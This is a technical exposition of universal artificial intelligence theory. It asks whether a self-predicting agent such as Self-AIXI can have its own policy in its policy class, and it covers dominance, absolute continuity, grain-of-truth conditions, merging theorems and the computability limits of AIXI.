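# Can an agent's policy class contain the agent's own policy?

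## How an agent can hold beliefs about its own policy

A self-predicting agent assigns probabilities to its own future actions as well as to what happens around it. The idea comes from universal artificial intelligence, a mathematical theory of how an agent with little or no limit on its computation would learn and act in an environment it does not know in advance. In this theory, a "belief" is only a probability that the agent uses in its calculations. A self-predicting agent's actions depend on its predictions of them, unlike the weather, which a forecast does not change.

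Suppose an agent has two buttons, left and right. It starts with three candidate descriptions of its own behaviour, each with weight 1/3: it always presses left, it alternates beginning with left, or it presses at random with equal chances. The agent presses left and then right. That sequence has probability 0 under the first candidate, 1 under the second and 1/4 under the third, so by Bayes' rule the weights become 0, 4/5 and 1/5. The agent then assigns probability 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.9 to pressing left next.

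The agent then works out how much reward each button would bring if the forecast described all its later presses, and it presses the better one. Suppose it presses the right-hand button. The alternating candidate's probability falls to zero as well, leaving only the random candidate, which describes the agent no better. The agent's actual rule is to compare the buttons using the forecast and press the better one, and that rule was never on the list. It is not obvious whether any list of candidates can include this rule, since the rule changes whenever the list does.

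### Histories, policies and values

At each step t, the agent takes an action a_t from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. A history h is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy π gives a probability π(a | h) to every next action after every history. An environment ν gives a probability ν(e | h, a) to every next percept after every history and action. The environment need not have a small set of states or return to earlier situations, and its percepts can depend on the entire history, so a maze, a card game and a market all qualify. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every finite history.

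The agent prefers rewards that come soon. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value of policy π in environment ν after history h is

V^π_ν(h) = (1 − γ) · E[ r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … | h ],

where E is the expected value when π chooses the actions and ν the percepts. The factor 1 − γ keeps values between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has value 1, and a single reward of 1 now with nothing afterwards has value 0.1.

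The action value Q^π_ν(h, a) is the value of taking action a now and following π from the next step on. Values and action values determine each other:

V^π_ν(h) = Σ_a π(a | h) · Q^π_ν(h, a)

Q^π_ν(h, a) = Σ_e ν(e | h, a) · [ (1 − γ) r + γ V^π_ν(h a e) ]

The optimal value V^opt_ν(h) is the highest value that any policy attains after h, and Q^opt_ν(h, a) is the value of taking a and acting optimally afterwards.

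### AIXI plans against a mixture of environments

An agent that does not know its environment can spread its belief over a countable class M of candidates, each with a positive prior weight w(ν). Its forecast of the next percept is the environment mixture

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a),

and after the percept e arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a). Candidates that gave the percept a high probability gain weight, and the others lose it.

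AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent that acts optimally with respect to ξ. After each history h, it takes the action a with the highest Q^opt_ξ(h, a). In the universal version, M contains every environment that a program can approximate in a certain sense, with more weight on simpler ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with those weights, but stresses that AIXI is not computable.

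Finding the optimal action value requires a very large calculation. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write the value as alternating maximums over actions and averages over the percepts that may follow, out to the horizon. With two actions, two possible percepts and twenty steps of lookahead, the tree of possible futures has 4^20 branches, about a trillion. The agent repeats the calculation after each real percept.

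AIXI needs no beliefs about its own policy. Its formula takes a maximum over actions at each future decision in the calculation, so the agent assumes it will choose optimally there.

### Self-AIXI forecasts its own actions

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced those future maxima with a forecast. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps a second mixture, over a countable class P of candidate policies with prior weights ω(π):

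ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) · π(a | h)

After the agent takes action a, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each candidate policy π by π(a | h) / ζ(a | h). This is the same update as for ξ, except that it uses the agent's own actions as evidence about policies instead of percepts as evidence about environments. The three-candidate example above was a policy mixture of this kind.

Self-AIXI then takes the action

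π_S(h) = argmax_a Q^ζ_ξ(h, a),

that is, the action with the best value on the assumption that ζ chooses every later action and ξ every percept. The agent maximises once, over the present action, and leaves everything after that to prediction. (Two formulas for Q^ζ_ξ are in circulation, which differ in whether the weights on policies take account of the action under evaluation.) Where two actions tie, the definition leaves the choice open. A variant in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) softens the maximum, so that better actions become more probable and no single one takes all the probability.

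A two-step problem without discounting shows how Self-AIXI differs from AIXI. The agent can stay where it is and collect 0.3, which ends the problem, or enter a room with two levers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. AIXI values the room at 1, because it will pull the good lever once inside. Self-AIXI values the room at the probability ζ assigns to its pulling the good lever, so it enters if that probability is 0.6 but stays and takes the 0.3 if it is 0.2. Once inside, though, Self-AIXI would certainly pull the good lever, because at the last decision it has no future actions of its own to predict and picks the action with the highest value. The forecast of 0.2 was therefore an error about its own behavior, and the agent loses 0.7 in reward by acting on it. The error may also persist, because an agent that never enters the room gets no direct evidence from its own actions about which lever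 it would pull.

The two agents agree in this problem when the forecast is accurate. More generally, the highest action value is at least the average of the action values under ζ, so by the agent's own estimates each choice is at least as good as the behaviour it predicted for itself. The chosen action then enters the history, ζ updates on it, and the next forecast can include the improvement. Catt and colleagues describe this as the agent predicting its own small improvements, and they hope that many of these add up to what AIXI achieves by planning.

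### Why replace search with self-prediction

Part of the appeal comes from game-playing programs. AlphaZero plays chess, shogi and Go with a neural network that suggests moves and a tree search that examines them. Its successor, MuZero, does the same without knowing the rules, using a model of the game that it learns. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained MuZero's network to match the moves that the search recommended, so that later searches started from better suggestions. MuZero used 800 simulated lines of play per search in board games and 50 in Atari games. After training, it still played Atari well with a single simulation, when the network alone picks the move. Schrittwieser and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had absorbed the benefits of search.

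This transfer is usually called policy distillation. How well it works depends on the quality of the learned suggestions. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) notes that a well-trained policy prior can greatly improve planning, while a poor one may make it less efficient. Catt and colleagues observe that such programs in effect predict their own policy improvements, but that the practice rests on heuristics, with little theory about when it leads to optimal behaviour. Self-AIXI is an attempt at that theory. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) calls Self-AIXI the extreme case of distillation, in which the interaction of a self-model and an environment model replaces planning entirely. The paper adds that Self-AIXI arguably fits human planning too, because people make plans without knowing which strategy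 they will end up following.

Catt and colleagues also ran a small experiment with an existing approximation of AIXI, which searches by sampling possible futures and learns with context-tree weighting, an efficient way to mix over predictors that look back a limited number of steps. The baseline chose actions in the sampled futures at random, while the self-predicting version drew them from a second context-tree mixture fitted to the agent's own past actions. Both versions ran for 10,000 steps in five small environments, with 500 simulations per action. Final average reward per step was higher with self-prediction in a cheese maze (1.08 against −1.0 for the baseline), the Tiger problem (0.5 against −0.29) and a 4×4 grid (0.24 against 0.0). It was about equal in Kuhn poker (1.93 against 1.98) and a biased rock-paper-scissors game (0.22 against 0.17).

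This is modest evidence. Each figure comes from one run. Both versions still search, so the comparison supports self-prediction as a guide to search but does not test the one-step agent in the definition. The design also did not ensure that a predictor with limited memory could represent the behaviour of an agent that runs 500 simulations before each move.

When several agents interact, an agent has another reason to hold beliefs about its own policy. If others are predicting it, it needs some idea of what it will do itself in order to predict them well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on Self-AIXI for this reason. Its agents predict their percepts and their own actions jointly, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. The benefits depend on a hypothesis class that contains the truth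 about both the agent and its surroundings, and Meulemans and colleagues consider ensuring this a central and non-trivial challenge.

Self-prediction is one way to avoid search. Another is to predict the return, meaning the reward that follows an action. AIQI, the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), does this by mixing over return predictors, and it uses no model of the environment.

### How hard a policy is to compute

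Whether a class can contain a policy depends largely on how hard that policy is to compute. The term "incomputable" is too coarse to describe this difficulty. Wyeth and colleagues distinguish four levels of computability, each of which includes the one before it.

- A function is computable if some program halts on every input with the exact value. A policy that presses left with probability 1/3 on even steps and 2/3 on odd steps is computable.
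- A function is estimable if some program, on request, returns its value to within any error one names. The number 1/√2 has no finite decimal expansion, but a program can deliver as many correct digits as anyone wants, so a policy that presses left with that probability is estimable.
- A function is lower semicomputable if some program produces guesses that never fall and that converge to the value from below, with no known error bound. The standard example is the probability that a universal computer halts when its program consists of coin flips. One can run all programs in parallel and add up the share that has halted so far. The total climbs towards the true value, and at no stage does anyone know how far it still has to go.
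- A function is limit-computable if some program produces guesses that converge, possibly moving up and down on the way, again with no known error bound. Let f(p) be 1 if program p runs forever and 0 if it halts. Guess 1, run p, and change the guess to 0 if p stops. The guess changes at most once, but while it stands at 1 nobody can be sure that it is final. Because it may have to fall, this is no approximation from below.

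Leike and Hutter use "computable" for what Wyeth and colleagues call estimable. They compare a limit-computation to an anytime algorithm, which gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped. They argue that an ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit-computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything above that level.

Forecasts tend to be harder to compute than the mixtures behind them. The probability of the next symbol is the probability of the history with that symbol added, divided by the probability of the history. If a program can only approximate both numbers from below, its estimate of their ratio may rise or fall as it runs. For example, Solomonoff's prior, the universal mixture for predicting sequences on which AIXI's ξ is modelled, is lower semicomputable, but its conditional probabilities are only limit-computable.

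Choosing the best action adds another difficulty. If the values of two actions agree to a million digits, a program that can only approximate them cannot tell whether they are equal or differ at a later digit. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not limit-computable, mainly because of such ties and because one standard definition of value over an infinite horizon is hard to compute. AIXI is therefore harder to compute than the environments in its own class. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) starts its analysis from this mismatch. Leike and Hutter also construct a limit-computable agent that comes within any chosen ε of optimal, which avoids the problem of ties.

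Programs can also have output probabilities that sum to less than one. For example, a program might flip coins to print "left" with probability 1/2 and "right" with probability 1/4, and otherwise loop forever. Its output probabilities sum to 3/4, and the remaining 1/4 is the probability that it never outputs an action. Such an assignment is a semimeasure, meaning that the probability of a sequence is at least the sum of the probabilities of its one-step continuations. In an ordinary probability measure, the two are equal. Solomonoff's prior is a semimeasure, and Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), attributes the gap to the positive probability that Solomonoff's prior gives to the sequence stopping after finitely many symbols.

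No general procedure can identify and remove every looping program beforehand, so a mixture over all programs includes some, and its probabilities can sum to less than 1. One can rescale them to sum to 1, here to 2/3 and 1/3, but Leike and Hutter classify the rescaled version of Solomonoff's prior as limit-computable and no longer lower semicomputable.

### The assumption that Self-AIXI's theorems need

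Catt and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that the expected gap in value between Self-AIXI's policy and AIXI's shrinks to zero. The proof needs ζ to become an accurate forecast of the agent's own actions, so it assumes that π_S belongs to P. Wyeth and Hutter classify this as a realizability assumption, the Bayesian requirement that the truth be one of the hypotheses. Catt and colleagues list it among the limitations of their results and leave the full investigation of policy classes to future work, including the search for non-trivial classes that satisfy the assumption. Wyeth and colleagues consider this a gap in the theory, since the 2023 paper doesn't construct any class for which it holds.

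AIXI makes a similar assumption about its environment, where it is fairly mild. The environment doesn't depend on which candidates the agent has listed, so a larger class M is more likely to contain the true one. Self-AIXI's policy, however, depends on the class P. Adding candidates to P changes the mixture ζ, which changes the action values and can change which action is best, so the enlarged class may need to contain a different π_S.

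## What it means for a class to contain the agent's policy

Catt and colleagues assume that π_S ∈ P, but the proof step that uses this assumption needs only a consequence of it. Let μ be the environment the agent actually faces. Together, π_S and μ determine the true probability of every set of histories. The agent's forecast, which combines ζ with ξ, assigns probabilities to the same sets. The literature uses similar words for several different conditions, five of which are easy to confuse.

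- Membership: π_S is an element of P.
- Positive weight: the prior ω gives π_S a weight above zero.
- Dominance: there is a constant c > 0 such that ζ gives every finite sequence of actions, under every sequence of percepts, at least c times the probability that π_S gives it.
- Absolute continuity: any set of infinite histories that has probability zero under the forecast also has probability zero in truth.
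- Mixture membership: ζ itself is an element of P.

Realizability means that the agent's policy belongs to the class and has positive weight. Positive weight implies dominance, and dominance implies absolute continuity if the environment also has positive weight in ξ. Neither implication holds in reverse. Whether the mixture itself belongs to the class is a separate question.

### An agent that always presses R

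Suppose a Self-AIXI agent knows that button R always gives reward 1 and button L always gives reward 0. Its policy class P contains two policies: "always press R", with prior weight 1/100, and "flip a fair coin at every step", with prior weight 99/100. Pressing R gives more immediate reward and never lowers the probability the agent assigns to pressing R later, so the agent presses R after every history. Its policy is therefore "always press R", which is in P.

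After n presses of R, Bayes' rule gives the true policy the weight

ω(always R | Rⁿ) = (1/100) / (1/100 + 99/100 · 2⁻ⁿ).

| Presses of R so far | Weight on "always R" | Forecast of R at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 0.99995 |

The middle column is also the probability that ζ assigns to the agent pressing R forever, since an endless run of R has probability zero under coin-flipping.

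The constant 1/100 forces the forecast to improve. The probability that ζ gives to a run of n presses is the product of its one-step forecasts, and this product can never fall below 1/100, because the true policy alone contributes that much. Each forecast of 1/2 or less would at least halve the product, so at most six can occur. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the general version: when the truth is deterministic and the mixture dominates it with constant c, a predictor that always guesses the likeliest symbol makes at most log₂(1/c) mistakes. A smaller prior therefore only delays learning. With a prior of one in a million, the true policy's weight would pass 1/2 after twenty presses.

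A prior of exactly zero is different because Bayes' rule multiplies the old weight, so the weight stays at zero. If the agent listed "always R" in its class but gave it no weight, it would forecast R with probability 1/2 forever. Membership in the class therefore doesn't affect the agent's forecasts unless the policy also has positive prior weight.

### Why the implications do not reverse

If π_S has positive weight, ζ dominates it with c = ω(π_S), because ζ is a sum that includes ω(π_S) times π_S and the other terms cannot be negative. But a mixture can also dominate policies that its class does not contain. Suppose a class contains only "always L" and "always R", each with weight 1/2. Its mixture behaves exactly like an agent that flips a coin once and presses the resulting button forever. Neither candidate behaves this way, yet ζ dominates the coin-flipping policy with c = 1. The theory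 uses dominance, so Wyeth and colleagues define Self-AIXI for any element that dominates the policy class, whether or not it is an explicit weighted average.

Absolute continuity is weaker than dominance because it ignores histories that almost surely do not happen. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example, restated here with buttons, in which an agent presses R with probability 2/3 until its first L and flips a fair coin from then on. The forecast is a fair coin throughout. The forecast's probability for n straight presses of R is (3/4)ⁿ times the true one. This ratio is about 0.003 after twenty presses and has no positive lower bound, so dominance fails. But the agent eventually presses L with probability 1, and after that the forecast is exactly right, so absolute continuity holds.

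Dominance can also fail because of percepts the environment never sends. Suppose the agent would switch to L for good after a red light, and neither of its two candidate policies does this. Then ζ does not dominate the agent's policy, because dominance must hold for every percept sequence. But if the environment never shows a red light, this failure does not affect how well the true and forecast histories match.

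Absolute continuity is a stronger condition than giving positive probability to every finite run that occurs. Suppose the true sequence is always R and the only candidate is a fair coin flip. The forecast gives n Rs in a row probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is positive for every n. But it gives the infinite run of R probability zero, when the true probability is 1, so absolute continuity fails and the forecast stays at 1/2.

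That one-candidate class also shows that mixture membership differs from the other senses. Its mixture ζ is the coin-flipping policy, so ζ belongs to P, while π_S, which still presses R, does not. The two-candidate class contains π_S but not ζ, because ζ gives R a probability of 0.505 at first and more later, which matches neither candidate.

It is easy to put a mixture into its own class. Catt and colleagues point out, for environments, that one can add ξ to M with some weight and scale the other weights down. The same method works for ζ. If ζ is added with weight 1/2, the new mixture is half the old mixture, which is ζ, plus half ζ, so it is still ζ. Since the forecast has not changed, neither has π_S, and if P lacked π_S before, it normally still does. However, ζ may be harder to compute than the other policies in P. Putting ζ in P is therefore harder when P may contain only policies of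 a certain computational difficulty. Wyeth and colleagues need ζ in such a class so that a best response to ζ is in the class too.

Whether P contains π_S also depends on the rewards, the prior weights and the discount factor, because changing any of these can change π_S. For example, if L gave a reward of 1 and R gave 0, π_S would be "always L", which is not in the two-candidate class. If the environment gives the same reward whatever the agent does, every policy fits the definition of π_S, and the question is whether P contains the one that the agent follows.

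### The merging theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the theorem behind these conditions in 1962. Let T be the true distribution over infinite sequences and Q the forecast. Their distance after a history h is

D(T, Q | h) = sup_A |T(A | h) − Q(A | h)|,

the largest disagreement about any event A, including events that concern the whole infinite future. The theorem says that if T is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then with T-probability 1 this distance goes to zero as the history grows. This is merging. In the example, the event on which the two disagree most is "R forever", so the distance is one minus the weight on the true policy, about 0.09 after ten presses.

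Dominance is enough for the theorem because an inequality that holds for all finite sequences carries over to all events. If Q gives every finite sequence at least c times its true probability, then T(A) ≤ Q(A)/c for every event A. So any event with forecast probability zero has true probability zero, which is absolute continuity.

Dominance also limits the forecaster's total error, which absolute continuity does not. If each one-step error is measured by relative entropy (the expected logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the forecast probability), the expected sum of these errors is at most ln(1/c). For c = 1/100, this limit is about 4.6, however long the agent runs.

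The agent forecasts percepts as well as actions, so the constants multiply. If the true environment has prior weight 1/50 and the agent's policy 1/100, the joint forecast dominates the true history distribution with constant 1/5,000. *A Model-Free Universal AI* states that, for every pair of an environment in M and a policy in P, the joint forecast converges to the distribution they produce together. Catt and colleagues use the distance D to bound differences in value, since the values of two policy–environment pairs after a history differ by at most the distance between the history distributions they produce.

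Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1994 that, under a mild condition on finite histories, a forecaster can learn the whole future (strong merging) only if absolute continuity holds. Weak merging requires only that forecasts of the next few steps become accurate. Suppose an agent presses R with a fixed unknown probability r, and the forecaster uses Laplace's rule, which gives R a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k presses of R in n presses. The forecast of the next press converges to r. But the rule gives probability zero to the event that the long-run share of R is exactly r, which is in fact certain, so the distance D stays at 1. This matters little to an agent with discount factor 0.9, because only about half a percent of its value lies more than fifty steps ahead.

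These results hold with probability 1, so they may still fail on some individual sequences. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) studies individual sequences. For computable measures, it uses merging to characterise the Martin-Löf random sequences, which are those that pass every effective statistical test for the true measure.

### Same program, same policy, same history

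The agent in the example runs a program that updates two weights, compares two values and presses the better button. The candidate "always R" could be a single line of code. Both programs implement the same policy, because they give the same probabilities after every history, so a class that includes "always R" contains the agent's policy even if it doesn't include the agent's program. Evidence could not favour either program. If the class listed both, each with weight 1/200, every update would multiply the two weights by the same number, and they would stay equal. An agent can therefore become certain of what it will do without learning anything about how it computes its actions.

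Programs that sometimes never answer complicate this a little. Wyeth and colleagues note that several such programs may share the same incomplete probabilities, and that their construction can fill in the missing probability differently for each program.

Two policies can also agree on every history the agent can produce (on-path) and disagree elsewhere (off-path). For example, "always press R" and "press R until the first L, then press L forever" both produce an endless run of R. They give every finite sequence of actions the same probability, so a mixture that dominates one dominates the other with the same constant, and nobody can tell them apart by watching the agent.

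Self-AIXI still needs off-path forecasts. To compare the buttons, it has to predict what would follow if it pressed L, an action to which its policy gives probability zero. After ten presses of R, "always R" has weight 0.91. If the agent's formula for action values updates the weights on the press it is considering, an L eliminates this candidate, and the agent evaluates L on the assumption that it would flip coins from then on. If the formula leaves the weights unchanged, the agent expects with probability 0.91 to go straight back to R. The agent has no evidence for either forecast because it has never pressed L. The difference is harmless here because R is the better choice either way, but in the room with two levers, a wrong forecast of this kind kept the agent out. Merging cannot correct such an error because the theorem covers only histories that the true policy produces. As one remedy,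 *A Model-Free Universal AI* proposes that Self-AIXI take a random action with a small probability ε at each step. No action then has probability zero, and P has to contain the policy with the random actions included.

### The grain of truth

The usual name for these conditions, "grain of truth", comes from game theory. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeatedly play the same game, each starting with private beliefs about the others' strategies. In an earlier discussion paper with the same title, they say that beliefs contain a grain of truth if each player gives some positive probability to the strategy the opponent has chosen. In the published article's abstract, they require only that beliefs be "compatible" with the true strategies, and Wyeth and colleagues take the condition of absolute continuity from the article. Kalai and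 Lehrer used this condition to show that players come to predict accurately and, if they respond optimally to their beliefs, to play close to equilibrium.

Later authors have used "grain of truth" for different conditions in the chain. Meulemans and colleagues use it to mean positive weight on the truth. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, citing a 1996 paper by Lehrer and Smorodinsky, uses it as a synonym for dominance. So a theorem that assumes a grain of truth may require less than membership, and a construction said to provide one may satisfy a stronger condition than a given theorem requires.

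Wyeth and colleagues distinguish two versions of this property, each defined for a class of strategies P together with a class of games. From one player's point of view, the game and the other players' strategies make up a single environment. The weak version requires that, whichever strategies from P the others use, this environment is absolutely continuous with respect to the player's beliefs and P contains a best response to those beliefs. The strong version requires the environment to be one of the player's hypotheses, with positive weight w. The true probability of any event is then at most 1/w times the forecast probability, which is the same kind of bound as dominance gives. The weak version is enough for their convergence result when the players know the game and repeat it. When the game is unknown, Wyeth and colleagues use a form of the strong version.

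Both versions have one part about what the beliefs cover and another about what the class contains. If a player considers only opponent strategies in P, but its best response to that belief lies outside P, then it is wrong about any opponent who reasons as it does. Likewise, a self-predicting agent that considers only policies in P is wrong about itself if π_S lies outside P.

### A class that contains its best responses

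The smallest solutions are trivial. If each player's class holds a single strategy, and these strategies are best responses to one another, both halves are satisfied, but the players have nothing to learn. Kalai and Lehrer discussed a better example, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Within a round, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

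The class consists of grim-trigger strategies g₀, g₁, g₂, … and g_∞. Strategy g_t cooperates until step t or until somebody defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. So g₀ always defects, and g_∞ never defects first.

Suppose a player is sure that the opponent uses some strategy from this class, with any prior over which one. Once anybody has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the player's best reply is to defect forever too. Before that, the only possible history of each length is the one in which everyone has cooperated, so the player only has to choose when to defect first, if ever. The best response is therefore always some g_s. For instance, a player who is nearly certain that the opponent uses g₁₀ may do best with g₉, which defects one step earlier. The class contains its own best responses for every prior and after every history, on-path or off.

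This property depends on the class being small. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that it breaks if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The opponent may now forgive a defection, so the agent can do better by cooperating again after defecting, which no grim-trigger strategy does. Leike and colleagues regard this as typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it reasons about. Wyeth and colleagues add that even the original class works for only one game, which the players already know.

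### The class of all policies

If P contains every policy, it contains the agent's own policy whatever the agent does, but any prior over P gives zero weight to all but countably many policies. At most 10 policies can have weight 1/10 or more, at most 100 can have weight 1/100 or more, and so on. P is uncountable even with two buttons and no percepts, because each deterministic policy is then an infinite sequence of L and R, and there are as many of these as there are real numbers between 0 and 1.

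No forecaster ζ can dominate the whole class, so a cleverer one doesn't help. For any ζ, there is a policy that always takes the action that is less likely under ζ. Its first twenty actions have a probability below one in a million under ζ, and this probability at least halves with every further step, so the constant c that dominance requires doesn't exist. A uniform prior over all sequences does give every finite history a positive probability, but it forecasts a fair coin at every step, so the agent learns nothing about itself from its actions.

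A class whose candidates all have positive weight is at most countable. The natural choice for a large class of this kind is the set of policies that some program can compute.

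## Why classes of computable policies leave the agent out

There are countably many programs, so one class can contain every computable policy, with positive weight on each. But a forecaster that learns every computable policy cannot be computable, and an agent that picks the best action under its forecasts must often solve a harder problem than any policy in the class does. Neither fact by itself proves that the agent's policy π_S lies outside the class, and in some environments it lies inside.

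### The policy that contradicts the forecast

For any forecaster ζ, the contrary policy always presses the button to which ζ assigns the lower probability, or L if both have probability exactly 1/2. No forecaster dominates its own contrary policy. If ζ is computable, so is its contrary policy, because the policy only has to compute ζ's forecast after each history and compare the two probabilities. So no computable ζ dominates all computable policies.

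For example, let ζ be Laplace's rule, which gives R a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) when k of the first n presses were R. The contrary policy then alternates between L and R, starting with L. Laplace's rule gives the first four presses probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5, which multiply to 1/30, and it gives the first twenty a joint probability of about one in 3.9 million. Alternation is a very simple policy, and a mixture over a class that included it would learn it quickly, but that mixture would have a different contrary policy.

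If a program can only approximate ζ's forecasts, it may be unable to tell whether one of them is exactly 1/2, so the argument needs a small change. At step t, the contrary policy computes the forecast to within 2⁻ᵗ⁻¹ and presses the button that looks less likely. ζ's probability for the policy's first t presses is then below 2.4 · 2⁻ᵗ, which still falls to zero. From here on, "computable" includes policies whose probabilities a program can approximate to any desired precision.

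The same argument limits which classes a program can list. Suppose a program lists computable policies with computable weights, and includes a coin-flipping policy so that no history has probability zero. The mixture ζ is then computable, because one can add up candidates until the remaining weight is negligible. Its contrary policy is also computable, but it is not on the list, since ζ dominates every policy on the list and does not dominate this one. Any class listed this way therefore omits some computable policy. No program can list the class of all computable policies, and the mixture over that class is not computable.

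In 1963, Hilary Putnam published a diagonal argument of this kind, which builds an object step by step so that it differs from every candidate somewhere. His target was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a project to determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam took the project's aim to be a universal learning machine and argued that no such machine is possible. Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin later revived the idea with a predictor that programs can only approximate from below. The policy that contradicts this predictor can't be approximated from below, so it is not among the hypotheses the predictor has to learn.

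In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) still judges the attempt unsuccessful because a generalised form of Putnam's argument applies to it. The predictor's forecasts of the next symbol are limit-computable, and every limit-computable forecaster has a limit-computable contrary policy.

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg showed that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of roughly n or more. His predictors are programs that guess the next symbol of a sequence, and a predictor learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length of its shortest program. Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that begins with a million random digits and continues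 with zeros forever. But for every predictor there is a computable sequence on which all its guesses are wrong. A program can generate that sequence by running the predictor and printing the opposite of each guess, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.

Legg also shows that n bits plus a term of order log n are enough. His predictor stores a number h, the count of programs of at most n bits that print forever. To guess symbol k + 1, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols, then copies one whose output matches the sequence so far. Once k is large enough, those h programs are exactly the ones that print forever. Storing h takes about n bits, and no much shorter program could compute it. The lower bound still holds when time and memory are limited, because printing the opposite of the predicted symbol takes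 almost no extra time or memory. Random guessing does not avoid the problem, since a program can estimate the guesser's probabilities and print the less likely symbol.

Suppose a self-predicting agent uses a forecaster that can learn every policy of up to a million bits. The forecaster is itself about a million bits long. The agent's program contains both the forecaster and a model of the environment, so it is longer than the description of any policy in the class. But the agent's policy may have a much shorter description. For example, the agent might always press R.

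### Mixing and choosing make a policy harder to compute

Solomonoff's prior is lower semicomputable, meaning it can be approximated from below, but Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that its forecasts of the next symbol are not. They consider sequences in which every second symbol repeats the one before it. If the forecasts were lower semicomputable, then a hypothesis that copies them for the other symbols and gives each repeat probability 1 would be lower semicomputable too. The prior dominates every such hypothesis, and it could dominate this one only if its forecasts of the repeats converged to 1 on all of these sequences, but on some they do not.

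An agent has to act at every step, so one might want to keep only the candidates that never stop. Removing the others can make the mixture harder to compute. Leike and Hutter study the version of the prior that drops every program that prints only finitely many symbols, and for some universal machines this version is not limit-computable. No finite amount of output shows that a program will print forever. The proof uses programs that print another 0 each time they finish one more stage of a search, so they print forever only if infinitely many searches succeed.

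AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine, as Leike and Hutter show in their paper on AIXI. If a program computed AIXI's action after every history, the following environment would be computable too. It gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 forever once the agent does anything else. AIXI's class contains this environment with some weight, say 1/1000. In this environment, AIXI gets 0 at every step and learns to expect the same in future, so the value it assigns to its own behaviour eventually falls below 1/1000. But the environment's weight never drops below 1/1000, because every reward so far had probability 1 under it. AIXI therefore values deviating at 1/1000 or more, so it would deviate. This is a contradiction, because deviating means doing something AIXI would not do.

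Choosing an exactly optimal action can be harder than computing the optimal values, because the agent may have to recognize when two actions are exactly tied. Leike and Hutter prove that this adds at most one level of the arithmetical hierarchy, and that an agent that accepts a loss of up to ε stays on the same level as the optimal values. In a known computable environment that never ends, the exactly optimal agent is limit-computable and the ε-optimal one is computable.

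For AIXI, the levels also depend on the definition of value. One definition counts every reward that arrives before the environment ends. Under this definition, an ε-optimal version of AIXI, whose value is within ε of the maximum, is limit-computable. Exact AIXI is limit-computable with a halting oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that correctly reports whether any program halts. The older definition counts only rewards in histories that continue forever, so an agent using it would prefer a reward of 0.01 in an environment that never ends to a reward of 1 after which the environment ends. AIXI is also harder to compute under the older definition, and for some universal machines even the ε-optimal version is not limit-computable.

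An example shows how ties can make Self-AIXI's policy incomputable even when the agent knows its environment. The environment spells out the text of a randomly chosen program p, lets the agent press one button for a possible reward, and gives no reward after that. L gives reward 1 with probability 1/2. R gives reward 1 with a probability that depends on p:

- If p never halts, the probability is 1/2.
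- If p halts after k steps and prints 1, it is 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹.
- If p halts after k steps and prints anything else, it is 1/2 − 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹.

These probabilities are estimable, because if a program has not halted after k steps, whatever it does later changes the probability by less than 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. Self-AIXI earns no reward after pressing a button, so its forecast of its later actions does not affect its choice, and it presses the better button.

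Suppose some program computed the agent's press for every p. One could then write a p that runs this program on p's own text, which programs can obtain by a standard construction. This p prints 0 if the answer is R, which makes L better, and 1 if the answer is L, which makes R better. The program's answer for p is therefore wrong, so the agent's policy is not computable, however the agent breaks ties. The policy is limit-computable, since one can guess L, run p, and change the guess to R if p prints 1.

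### When the agent does contradict its forecast

The contrary policy shows that ζ lies outside the class of computable policies. It doesn't show whether π_S does too, because Self-AIXI presses the better button rather than the less likely one.

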